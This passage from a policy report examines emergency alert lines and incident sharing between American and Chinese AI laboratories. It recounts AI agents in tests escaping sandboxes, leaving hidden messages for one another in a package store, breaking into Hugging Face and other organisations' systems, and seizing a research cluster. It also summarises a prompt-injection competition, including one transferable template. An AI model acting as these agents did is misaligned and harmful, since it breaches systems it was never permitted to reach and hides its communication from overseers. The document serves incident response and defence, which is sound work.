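Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead the American end of the line and CAISI provide the technical knowledge. The State Department already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms-control notices with other governments, and CAISI is the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. An American centre could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, they suggest pairing the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that oversees security assessments of models before release. The CAC might also lead alone, which would put the line closer to technical experts.

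Asia Society's survey of the two bureaucracies gives reasons to doubt that any single agency could do the job:

| Agency | What it would bring | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Bessent's backing from the president | A traditional role in AI, and enough staff |
| CAISI | Experience of testing models, and ties to developers | Power over a model's release |
| US National Security Agency | Technical skill and political weight | Distance from intelligence work |
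| US Energy Department | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024 | A remit beyond its specialist fields |
| Chinese foreign ministry | The role of representing China abroad | Technical capacity, rank and budget |
| CAC | Authority over the registration of AI services, and access to top leaders | Specialisation in frontier risks |
| CnAISDA, China's AI safety association | Links to Chinese experts and laboratories | Government authority, and testing of its own |

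The two assessments disagree most about the CAC. Elmgren and Koh credit it with technical fluency. Asia Society describes it as a regulator of online content and data that relies on outside technical bodies, and finds that no Chinese agency specialises in evaluating frontier risks. Asia Society's objection matters less for an alert line, because whoever answers a warning needs to understand it only well enough to send it to the right company, and the CAC already knows which companies have registered models. Judging whether a new model could help build a weapon is much harder, but the line would seldom require that judgement.

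CAISI has different weaknesses. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because Burns had worked at Anthropic. Developers also choose whether to let CAISI test their models. It can ask a laboratory to search its logs at short notice, but it cannot require the search.

For now, the officials who negotiated the channel come from finance and trade. Neither the Treasury nor He Lifeng's trade team is an obvious place to send an engineer's warning, so the handover to operating agencies would be an early sign of whether the two governments intend the channel to work. Asia Society warns that a channel endorsed by leaders is unlikely to last without the bureaucracy to follow up.

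### Does a government line make company contact unnecessary?

There is a reasonable case for leaving everything to governments. Only a government can give an official assurance that an attack was an accident. A company has an interest in playing down its mistakes, and it may not know whether its government was involved. If OpenAI told Alibaba one thing while the State Department told China's foreign ministry another, Chinese officials would have to guess which message was true. A Chinese laboratory would probably show any American message to its government anyway.

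Officials may also learn of incidents without a company channel. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights, and China's rules call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers about 72 hours to report.

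Those deadlines are too slow for an emergency. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did most of their work over a weekend, and would have finished before a 72-hour report was due. A report to a state authority in New York would still have to reach the federal officials who talk to Beijing. The laws will help officials learn from incidents, but in an emergency somebody at the laboratory has to make a phone call long before the report is ready.

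Suppose an American laboratory realises that one of its agents has entered Alibaba's servers. If each role in Elmgren and Koh's plan had a separate office, the laboratory would tell CAISI, CAISI would tell the State Department, and the State Department would tell China's foreign ministry. The ministry would tell the CAC, which would tell Alibaba. The warning would take five steps to reach someone who can disconnect a server, and Alibaba may have to send its first technical question back the same way. A joint desk in each capital would cut this to three steps, and a direct call would cut it to one.

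If the laboratory does not know that the agent is its own, as happened at OpenAI in July, Alibaba would have to call every American laboratory in turn, with no assurance that any of them would check. A government desk could send one description of the attack to all of them. CAISI could start with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, with which it has evaluation agreements. The government line would probably be faster in this case, provided each laboratory had given CAISI an emergency contact.

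So the government channel needs company contacts to support it, whether or not laboratories in the two countries may contact each other directly. Asia Society expects that any agreement between the governments will need a way to draw on the small expert teams inside the laboratories. Without those teams, an official could pass on a warning but could not answer follow-up questions about it.

Laboratories could also exchange useful messages that governments would not want on their line. Elmgren and Koh reserve that line for urgent, large-scale emergencies. A near miss, or a flaw in an open-source tool that both countries' laboratories use, would usually fall below that threshold. Lowering the threshold would fill the line with routine notices and make a real alarm easier to miss. This seems the best argument for a company channel, because it gives the laboratories a role that the government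 line does not fill.

In an emergency, the sensible rule would be for a laboratory to alert its own government and the affected company at the same time. The message to the company would describe what the system is doing and how to stop it, and leave questions of intent to officials. Requiring government approval first would bring back most of the delay that a direct channel is meant to avoid. Security agencies might still insist on approval for some incidents, especially when the technical details would help an attacker.

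### Where laboratories could fit in

Laboratories could start by registering an emergency point of contact with their own government's desk. American developers could do this through CAISI. In China, the CAC already deals with developers over registration and security assessments, and Asia Society thinks CnAISDA is on good terms with the leading laboratories. Asia Society also finds that Chinese government testers have worked less closely with laboratories than CAISI has, so staff at the Chinese desk might need more time to learn whom to call.

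The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would also give companies a way to take part. Laboratories do much of the testing of their own models, so officials who wanted a useful discussion would have reason to bring company engineers. The engineers could compare methods with officials present and exchange contact details. Godek and Elmgren's subgroups would serve the same purpose, and their work on definitions needs people who can recognize an incident in a log file.

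State governments offer another route. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might move slowly, and that California could go first to build trust and an institutional framework. California is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its reporting law already covers both. But a state cannot run foreign policy, and his suggestion would need more detail before a Chinese company could rely on it.

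Chinese laboratories would also care about who wrote the rules. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports and methods of testing models, but says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States defines alone. Chinese laboratories might therefore reject an invitation to adopt CAISI's procedures or the Frontier Model Forum's existing terms, but could accept a short procedure that both sides had drafted.

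The governments could make room for a company channel by adding one sentence to the record of their next dialogue, allowing laboratories to contact each other about technical incidents as long as they inform their own governments at the same time. American companies might see this permission as a convenience, but a Chinese engineer would probably want to have seen it before answering a call from OpenAI.

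## How would an emergency line between companies work?

An emergency line between laboratories would consist of a duty desk at each company, a way for each desk to prove its identity, and an agreed format for the first message. None of this is technically hard. The line would fail if the company with the problem noticed it too late, or if the company receiving the warning did nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both noticed problems late in the summer of 2026, and the hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a long record of unanswered calls.

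### Who knew what in July 2026

This chronology of the Hugging Face intrusion comes from the companies' own statements. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, said that nobody yet knew which model had powered the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On Sunday 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security team to the company's own test runs. A day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents in those runs had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found one of OpenAI's server names during its investigation. On 21 July OpenAI announced its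 part in the attack.

The two companies were already in contact about the intrusion on 17 July, and together they probably had enough evidence to work out whose agents were responsible. They didn't compare their evidence for another three days. A standard form with fields for account names and network addresses might have prompted them to do so sooner.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled another security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response. An emergency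 line between companies can help only if the warning first reaches someone inside the company who can send it.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It began on Thursday 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It eventually reviewed 141,006 runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company notified the three organisations on Monday 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third.

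This is the best available evidence of what a warning can do. A short public statement by a rival led Anthropic to find, in about a day, something it had missed for three months. But Anthropic did not tell the victims until after the weekend, although it may have needed the time to confirm its findings. It evidently could not find an emergency contact for the third organisation.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August a further incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.

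### What a warning would have changed in China

Chinese laboratories publish their models on Hugging Face, so the intrusion concerned them directly. However, Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July had already advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack's connection to its tests a day after discovering it. If it had called DeepSeek and Zhipu as soon as it knew, they would have learned of the connection roughly a day sooner.

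A question from the victim, Hugging Face, would have been more useful. If it had sent every large laboratory a list of identifiers on 14 July, OpenAI might have found the match up to six days sooner. OpenAI would have benefited most, because its agents kept attacking the company's internal network until 19 July, when they took administrative control of a research cluster.

Chinese laboratories could have answered the same question, though a "no" from Zhipu would have covered only its own tests and accounts, because Zhipu cannot see what people do with the models they download from it. Hugging Face did not know whether it faced a closed model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model that anyone could have downloaded.

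A warning could also have prompted Chinese laboratories to search their own records, as Anthropic did. They could have started from OpenAI's public statement, but OpenAI did not publish its full account until 26 August. A private message in July could have listed the behaviour to look for in old test logs without explaining how the agents had escaped. That might have saved a laboratory up to five weeks, if it ran similar tests and kept the logs.

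Hugging Face got help from China without an emergency line, by using a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It now advises defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident. Emergency desks should also have one ready, since a warning may come with attack logs that a commercial model will not process.

### From an alarm to a message

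A laboratory should send a warning, without waiting for proof, when it has good reason to think that an AI system it was running, or a stolen copy of one, has reached another company's systems. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A line between companies could build on that rule by having the laboratory pause the system first, then send a message as soon as it found signs of an outside victim in its logs. A company under attack by an unknown agent should also be able to use the line to ask whose it is.

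The duty officer has to be able to send the message without waiting for the chief executive or the lawyers. A second on-call engineer could check it first, which would catch some mistakes and take only a few minutes. OpenAI says its revised response plan will specify in advance who decides about notifying affected parties. For an emergency line, someone with that authority must be on duty at all hours.

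The desks could exchange encryption keys and call-back numbers in person when they join, so that they can later verify each other's identity. Each message would carry a digital signature, and the receiver could confirm it through a second route. Recognizing a caller's voice is weak evidence of identity now that AI can clone voices. The equipment should also be kept off the company's ordinary network. In July the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Agents involved in a future incident could likewise use a laboratory's usual accounts to send messages about it.

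The first message should be in writing, which gives the receiver time to translate it and pass it to the right engineer. Freeman and McFarland note in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) that the first line between Washington and Moscow carried telegraph messages for a similar reason. They also favour letting the receiver acknowledge a message without formally replying.

The American and Chinese militaries already have a form for requesting a call on their Defense Telephone Link. The requester fills in the names and titles of both parties, the type of line, a preferred time and an alternative, and only one item covers the reason for the call. A company's message, by contrast, has to be useful before anyone has arranged a conversation. In the invented example below, an AI agent from an American laboratory has entered a Chinese company's servers.

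| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Real incident, not a drill. Message 1. |
| Time sent | 14 March, 02:10 UTC (10:10 in Beijing) |
| Sender | Duty officer, Laboratory A. Confirm by calling the number registered for this desk. |
| What has happened | An AI agent from one of our tests has entered servers that appear to be yours. |
| Systems reached | Two servers in your Singapore data centre, addresses attached |
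| First and last seen | 13 March, 23:40 UTC; 14 March, 01:58 UTC |
| How to recognise it | Account names, file fingerprints and network addresses attached as plain text |
| How to stop it | Disable the three listed accounts and block the listed addresses. |
| What we have done | Ended the test at 02:00 UTC. Programs the agent left on your servers may still be running. |
| How sure we are | Confident that the agent is ours. We do not know whether it copied data. |
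| What we ask | Acknowledge within 15 minutes, then search your logs for the identifiers. |
| Who else knows | Our government's contact desk, told at the same time |
| Next message | 03:10 UTC, or earlier if we learn more |

The form has no field for blame, the model's test scores or the method of attack. The receiver can disconnect an intruder without knowing how it got in, and a full description could help someone repeat the attack. If the receiver has to fix a flaw in its software, the sender can name the affected component and send the details later. Elmgren and Koh suggest that a shared template for the governments' line draw on existing schemes, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. The framework's categories would help with records afterwards, but a duty officer shouldn't have to classify an incident before reporting it.

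### What the receiver may do, and when governments hear

The receiving officer would acknowledge the message, check the signature and search the company's logs. If the search found the identifiers, the officer would need authority to disable accounts and disconnect servers at once. The company could then send a second message reporting whether the search had found anything. The receiving company would not have to explain its security arrangements, and the warning would give it no right to enter the sender's systems.

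The companies would also agree to use the information only for defence and to keep it from the public for a set period. They could not sensibly promise to keep it from their governments. A laboratory should tell its government as soon as it sends or receives a first message.

Most legal deadlines are longer than that. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that California requires notice within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A Chinese duty officer could use those levels to decide which officials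 to notify, but should send the warning before choosing a level.

### The hotlines that nobody answered

The case for an AI hotline between the governments predates these incidents. Ruhl (2024) made it in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published shortly after the first Geneva talks in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. For AI, Ruhl likewise proposes a hotline for civilian and military incidents and an agreement on what to report, which could include advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI.

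In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell China's military that the system's behaviour is unintended. A company line would be useless here, because only the American military can speak for its equipment. Laboratories could do more in the other scenario, the runaway AI system in a third country. Their engineers might recognise its behaviour and cut off any accounts it was using. But a line limited to American and Chinese companies would not include the developer that could shut the system down.

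Ruhl admits that Beijing has a history of ignoring such lines. In 1999, after American forces accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island, and Ambassador Joseph Prueher could not get through to the foreign ministry. Freeman and McFarland put the wait at 12 hours, and the Los Angeles Times (2001) put it at almost half a day. According to Pacific Forum, a research institute, China answered no calls for 24 hours.

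It is also unclear why the ministry did not answer in 2001. ADST's oral history from the embassy, *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), reports that there was "no one home" at the ministry at eight on a Sunday morning. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days*, Prueher says the ministry was not accepting American calls. A desk staffed outside office hours would solve the first problem, but not a refusal to take calls.

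The Pentagon said it requested a secure call immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, according to the South China Morning Post. China's defence ministry declined, and later said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

Beijing did not want to talk in 2023, and its refusal had little to do with the 48 hours' notice that Elmgren and Koh count against the Defense Telephone Link. That notice applies to ordinary calls. In a crisis, the link's crisis annex, which the USC US-China Institute has published, allows either side to request a call without any notice and to propose another officer if the first is unavailable, so the rules allowed an immediate conversation in 2023. The annex does give the receiving side 24 hours to answer the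 request, which would be far too slow for a runaway agent.

The link has worked at least once. In autumn 2020, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to attack. Freeman and McFarland think Beijing welcomed the call because it feared an imminent strike. They partly credit private experts, who had told the Pentagon about China's worries.

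### Which failures would carry over to companies

Companies could also miss emergency calls when their offices are empty, but a duty roster can prevent that. Since the July attack, Hugging Face has improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

Fear of speaking without permission is harder to fix. According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese officials wait for the top leadership to decide on a response, and junior officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government. An engineer at Alibaba might have similar worries about answering a message from OpenAI. But a line between companies, unlike a military hotline, can be useful even if the recipient never replies, because a company that receives a warning can still disconnect the intruder from its own servers.

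Freeman and McFarland also describe a Chinese suspicion that hotlines are "seatbelts for speeders" that make Americans more willing to take military risks near China. Chinese officials could similarly object that an emergency line would make laboratories more willing to run dangerous tests, because they could notify the victims afterwards. After the summer of 2026, that objection would not be unreasonable. Laboratories could best respond by showing that they had tightened controls on their tests as well as agreeing to report accidents.

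Chinese strategists also see crises as chances to gain leverage, which gives them another reason not to answer a call. A company with an intruder on its servers has much less to gain from delaying its answer. It might publish the warning to embarrass a competitor, which is one reason to agree on a period of secrecy beforehand.

### Keeping the line in use

David Sedney, who negotiated the military link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered American test calls and thanked callers for holiday greetings. When the subject was more sensitive, he said, they promised to check with their leaders, but nothing followed. Drills that only test whether somebody answers will therefore miss the most important failure, which is that a call is answered but never gets a substantive reply.

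A better drill would require the company receiving the message to act on it. The companies could agree to use ordinary customer accounts to plant harmless markers in each other's logs. Some weeks later, at an unannounced hour, one company would send a message marked as a drill and ask the other to find the marker and disable the account. They would record how long each step took, and run some of the drills on Sundays and during public holidays in both countries. Whatever a laboratory thought of its rival, it would benefit from learning that its own staff could not complete the exercise in two hours.

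The military annex provides for a yearly review of all proposed calls, which would also suit companies. Godek and Elmgren find that dialogues between the two countries can last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. Drills alone might not keep engineers interested, so an occasional genuine query would help, though routine reports of software flaws should go elsewhere.

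### False alarms, deception and silence

A false alarm would usually take the receiver an hour or two of searching, but it could do much more harm if a nervous officer disconnected a service that customers depend on. The sender would therefore state on the form how sure it is, and the receiver would check its own logs before deciding what to do. A sender that found it was wrong would withdraw the warning straight away. Frequent false alarms would teach people to ignore the line, but the failures in the summer of 2026 came from reacting too little. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks and did not take them seriously enough.

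Deception is a more serious worry. The Washington Times (2020) reported that American specialists and officials increasingly feared new crisis lines with China could be used for attack or deception. A rival could send a false warning to make a laboratory shut down servers during a product launch, or hide malicious code in an attachment. Limiting messages to plain text and forbidding staff to run anything the sender supplies would reduce these risks. The best protection against an invented incident is for the receiver to check its own logs.

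Logs would help less against a partly true message. An attacker could identify three compromised accounts and omit a fourth, hoping the receiver would stop looking. A signature proves only who sent the message, so the receiver should treat the list of identifiers as the start of its search.

The objection with the most history behind it is that Beijing could order its laboratories to stop answering. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, suggests that the unanswered call of 2023 could foreshadow an AI hotline going unused. The line's technical subject would not necessarily protect it. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change as well as military ones.

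An American laboratory could also be the one to stay silent. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face intrusion, a White House official accused Moonshot AI of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips and copying American models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). If an American laboratory had discovered its agent on Moonshot's servers that month, it would have had good reason to call, but its lawyers might well have wanted to ask Washington first.

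Freeman and McFarland recommend building some channels outside government, because China tends to suspend official contact in a crisis. A line between companies might therefore last a little longer, unless either government directly ordered them to stop using it. Laboratories should agree to send warnings even when they expect no reply, because the recipient can still use them to protect itself. A query like the one Hugging Face needed to send is useful only if somebody answers.

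## What could the laboratories tell each other about incidents and vulnerabilities?

American and Chinese laboratories could tell each other about flaws in software that both countries' laboratories run, weaknesses that many models share, near misses in their own tests, and signs that outsiders are misusing their models. Most of what a laboratory learns about such dangers is not urgent enough for an emergency line. The laboratories would probably do best to start with near misses, because accounts of them are useful to both sides and would do relatively little harm if leaked.

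| Information | Who gains most | How long it stays useful | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in shared software | Everyone who runs the software | Until users install the fix, often weeks | Attackers break into systems that lack the fix |
| Weakness shared by many models | Laboratories with less resistant models | Months, or as long as people run the old weights | Attackers get a method that works on many products |
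| Incident or near miss | Laboratories that run similar tests | Months or years | Embarrassment, lawsuits, some knowledge of the sender's systems |
| Misuse by outsiders | The provider the culprit turns to next | Days for account details, months for methods | Culprits change tactics, and innocent customers lose privacy |

### Flaws in software that both sides run

Coordinated disclosure was developed for software. The finder reports a flaw privately to the program's maintainers, who confirm it by reproducing the failure. The two sides then agree on an embargo, a period in which neither tells the public. Ninety days is a common limit. Meanwhile, the maintainers write and test a fix, which they release together with a public description of the flaw. They withhold the description until then because it would help attackers as well as defenders, and users would not yet have a fix to install.

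This custom already works between the two countries. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the Log4Shell flaw, which affected servers around the world, to the American foundation that maintains the software library containing it. A laboratory that finds such a flaw can report it directly to the maintainers without a channel to its rival.

AI is increasing the number of vulnerability reports. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a congressional committee, describes an AI agent that found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a very common open-source database, during a government-run contest in 2024. A year later, Google's Big Sleep agent had found roughly 20 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code.

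Suppose an AI agent at an American laboratory finds a file that crashes an open-source library for unpacking compressed data. Laboratories in both countries use the library to load training data. On day 1 an engineer reproduces the crash and confirms that a malicious file could let an attacker take over the machine. On day 2 she sends the maintainers the file, an explanation and the agent's draft patch. They confirm the flaw on day 4. On day 8 they discover that the draft patch stops this file but not a slightly different one, so they write a better patch, test it on older versions and agree to publish on day 30.

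On day 27 the maintainers announce when they will release the fix and how serious the flaw is, but give no other details about it. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has a similar practice. The maintainers publish the fix at 01:00 UTC so that engineers are at work in both Beijing (9 a.m.) and San Francisco (late afternoon or early evening). Attackers can then compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw, perhaps within hours if they have a good model, so the laboratories have to install the fix before they do. The laboratories could help each other by listing the AI tools that contain their own copy of the affected library, because those copies may not update automatically.

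The American laboratory should not tell Chinese laboratories about the flaw before day 30. Every extra recipient could leak it, and a Chinese company may have to pass it on to the authorities. But if someone is already exploiting the flaw, the American laboratory could ask the maintainers to publish a temporary measure, such as refusing one type of file, before the fix is ready.

Long embargoes will also become harder to justify. If one laboratory's agent can find a flaw, a rival's agent may find it the same month, and an open-weight model may be able to find it a few months later. Laboratories in both countries could agree to check AI-found flaws by hand before reporting them and to send a tested patch where possible, which would save volunteer maintainers a lot of work.

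A disclosure can also look like an accusation. When China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, Alibaba banned the model. It is unclear whether anyone told Anthropic privately first. A private report would have let Anthropic confirm or dispute the finding before customers acted on it. Xiao lists AI vulnerability notification as a subject for a channel between the governments, but a technical question like this one could go straight to the company.

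### Weaknesses that many models share

The best recent evidence on whether attacks on one laboratory's models also work on another's comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. The entrants hid instructions in material that an agent would read while working, such as an email or a code file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, which included ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

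The researchers then chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against the other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus, but worked on other less resistant models 25% to 64% of the time. One template, which tells the agent it is inside a simulation with a control panel, worked on nine models with only small changes.

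These figures are rough. The test included only 44 attacks on Opus, and entrants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which may inflate the results. Entrants also saw more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker usually would, and the models are now about a year old. Even so, the difference between the two directions is very large.

Anthropic would therefore learn little from a list of attacks on Qwen, and a one-for-one trade would be a poor deal for the American side because Alibaba could learn a great deal from a list of attacks on Claude. An American laboratory might still want to warn Chinese developers, because people around the world, including at American companies, use their open-weight models. It would make sense for the laboratory to fix its own model first and then describe the pattern without sending working examples, since a leaked attack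 on Claude would probably work on many other models on the market.

The competition suggests an easier way to begin. Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner laboratory the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and gave the full data to CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. They name no Chinese laboratory as a partner. They publicly released 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Gray Swan could offer DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba all the attacks on their own models, and no American laboratory would have to reveal anything about its own models.

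It is harder to say what the recipients could do with such a report, because coordinated disclosure doesn't suit AI models well. A flaw in a software library can be reported to its maintainers, but no single party is responsible for fixing an attack that works on nine models from different companies. The finder has to choose whom to tell, and everyone else stays exposed. Reported attacks are also harder to confirm. Some attacks in the competition failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so a laboratory could try a reported attack twice without success and still be vulnerable to it.

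The biggest difficulty with sharing vulnerabilities is fixing them. The developer of a closed model can block a reported trick on its own servers, though an attacker may get around the block by rewording the request. Removing the underlying weakness usually takes more training, which doesn't change open weights that are already released. An embargo on a flaw in those weights has no obvious end date, because publishing the flaw will always help people who attack the old copies. Whoever finds the flaw could tell the cloud companies that host the model, which can add filters, and publish only a general description.

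### Accounts of incidents and near misses

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion describes a near miss that other laboratories could have learned from. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a commercial product that companies use to store software packages. In early July, the agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They later escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same product.

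These events called for two warnings to different recipients. JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, needed the details of the flaw under embargo. Every laboratory that tests agents in a sandbox could have benefited from knowing that agents were using a package store as a message board, and OpenAI could have told them without explaining how to break into any system.

If OpenAI had told its competitors at the start of June, Anthropic might have searched its old tests about seven weeks earlier than it did and found the intrusion from April. Chinese laboratories that test agents in a similar way could have searched their own logs too, without having to trust OpenAI.

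However, laboratories can't report near misses they don't recognise. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs. If a channel had covered only serious incidents, OpenAI would probably have reported nothing through it before July. It would be better for each laboratory to send a short monthly list of things its agents did that surprised the staff, whether or not anyone thought them dangerous.

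The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of May 2026 also recommends voluntary sharing of near misses, and warns that companies will share less if taking part triggers a legal duty to report. That duty would be an even greater concern in exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories, because each laboratory would face two governments. The monthly list should therefore describe behaviour and lessons but leave out customers' names, because including them could turn an exchange between engineers into evidence for a regulator.

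An account of an incident reveals something about the sender. A rival that reads of agents breaking into a package store learns that the sender has agents capable of it. But OpenAI eventually published far more than that. The most useful information for another laboratory is where to look, and that reveals little about how to build a better model.

### Signs of misuse by outsiders

When a laboratory bans a criminal's account, the criminal can move to another provider, which may well be Chinese. A warning is most useful to that provider. Someone whom Claude has refused to help with a pathogen could try Moonshot AI's model, Kimi, the same day. If warned, Moonshot could watch for similar requests on its own service, but it would not see them if the person had downloaded the weights and was running the model independently.

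Criminal misuse is easier to discuss than state hacking. According to Meserole, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents in cyberattacks. An American laboratory will not send Alibaba details of a campaign it attributes to the Chinese state, and Alibaba could hardly act on them if it did. Meserole also describes unskilled criminals who use AI to make and sell ransomware, and neither government has an obvious reason to protect them.

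Account names and network addresses stop being useful within days, once the culprit notices the ban. Sharing them also poses the greatest risk to privacy, because a laboratory may have identified the wrong customer, and a report to a company in another country could expose that person to that country's police. Methods stay useful for longer. A laboratory could, for instance, describe how a group splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts without naming the group. It should leave out how it detected the method, since that would help the next group avoid detection.

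### What Western laboratories already share

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three categories of information. *Vulnerabilities* include jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. *Threats* include the people who try to break into or manipulate models. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause great harm, such as skill with biological weapons. American laboratories would probably be least willing to share the last category with Chinese ones, because it describes what their newest models can do.

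The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year in which the members' experts and lawyers defined the agreement's scope and set up legal protections. All six companies are American, and a version with Chinese members would presumably take longer.

Before the agreement, the Forum had tried something simpler. It arranged for researchers at other member companies to receive notice and a briefing when Anthropic was publishing research on jailbreaks and when OpenAI was publishing reports on misuse. American and Chinese laboratories could do the same with little risk. The information will become public anyway, so a leak would do limited damage, and the recipient would gain a few days to test its own models before publication.

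Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used this information to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum reports that the exchange has made members' models safer, but it has published no figures or detailed examples, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

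The agreement allows recipients to use shared information only for listed purposes, all connected with safety or security. A company may use a shared jailbreak to strengthen its filters, test its model or create training data that closes a known safety gap. The rule is worth copying, though it depends on companies keeping their word. A member that broke it would risk losing the trust of five companies it deals with constantly, but a Chinese laboratory does not yet have that kind of relationship with them.

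In September 2026 OpenAI announced wider cooperation with Anthropic and Google. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the three had been working together on safety for several weeks and compared it to cooperation among airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He saw no need for a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, but in June Meserole had asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law.

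The three companies also plan a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would be modelled on the industry regulator for American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If a Canadian company sees the plan that way, Chinese companies are likely to as well.

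### What distillation does to Chinese membership

The Forum intends to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. DeepSeek or Zhipu would qualify on purely technical grounds. But Bloomberg revealed in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who distil their models, so a Chinese member would be joining a body that investigates it.

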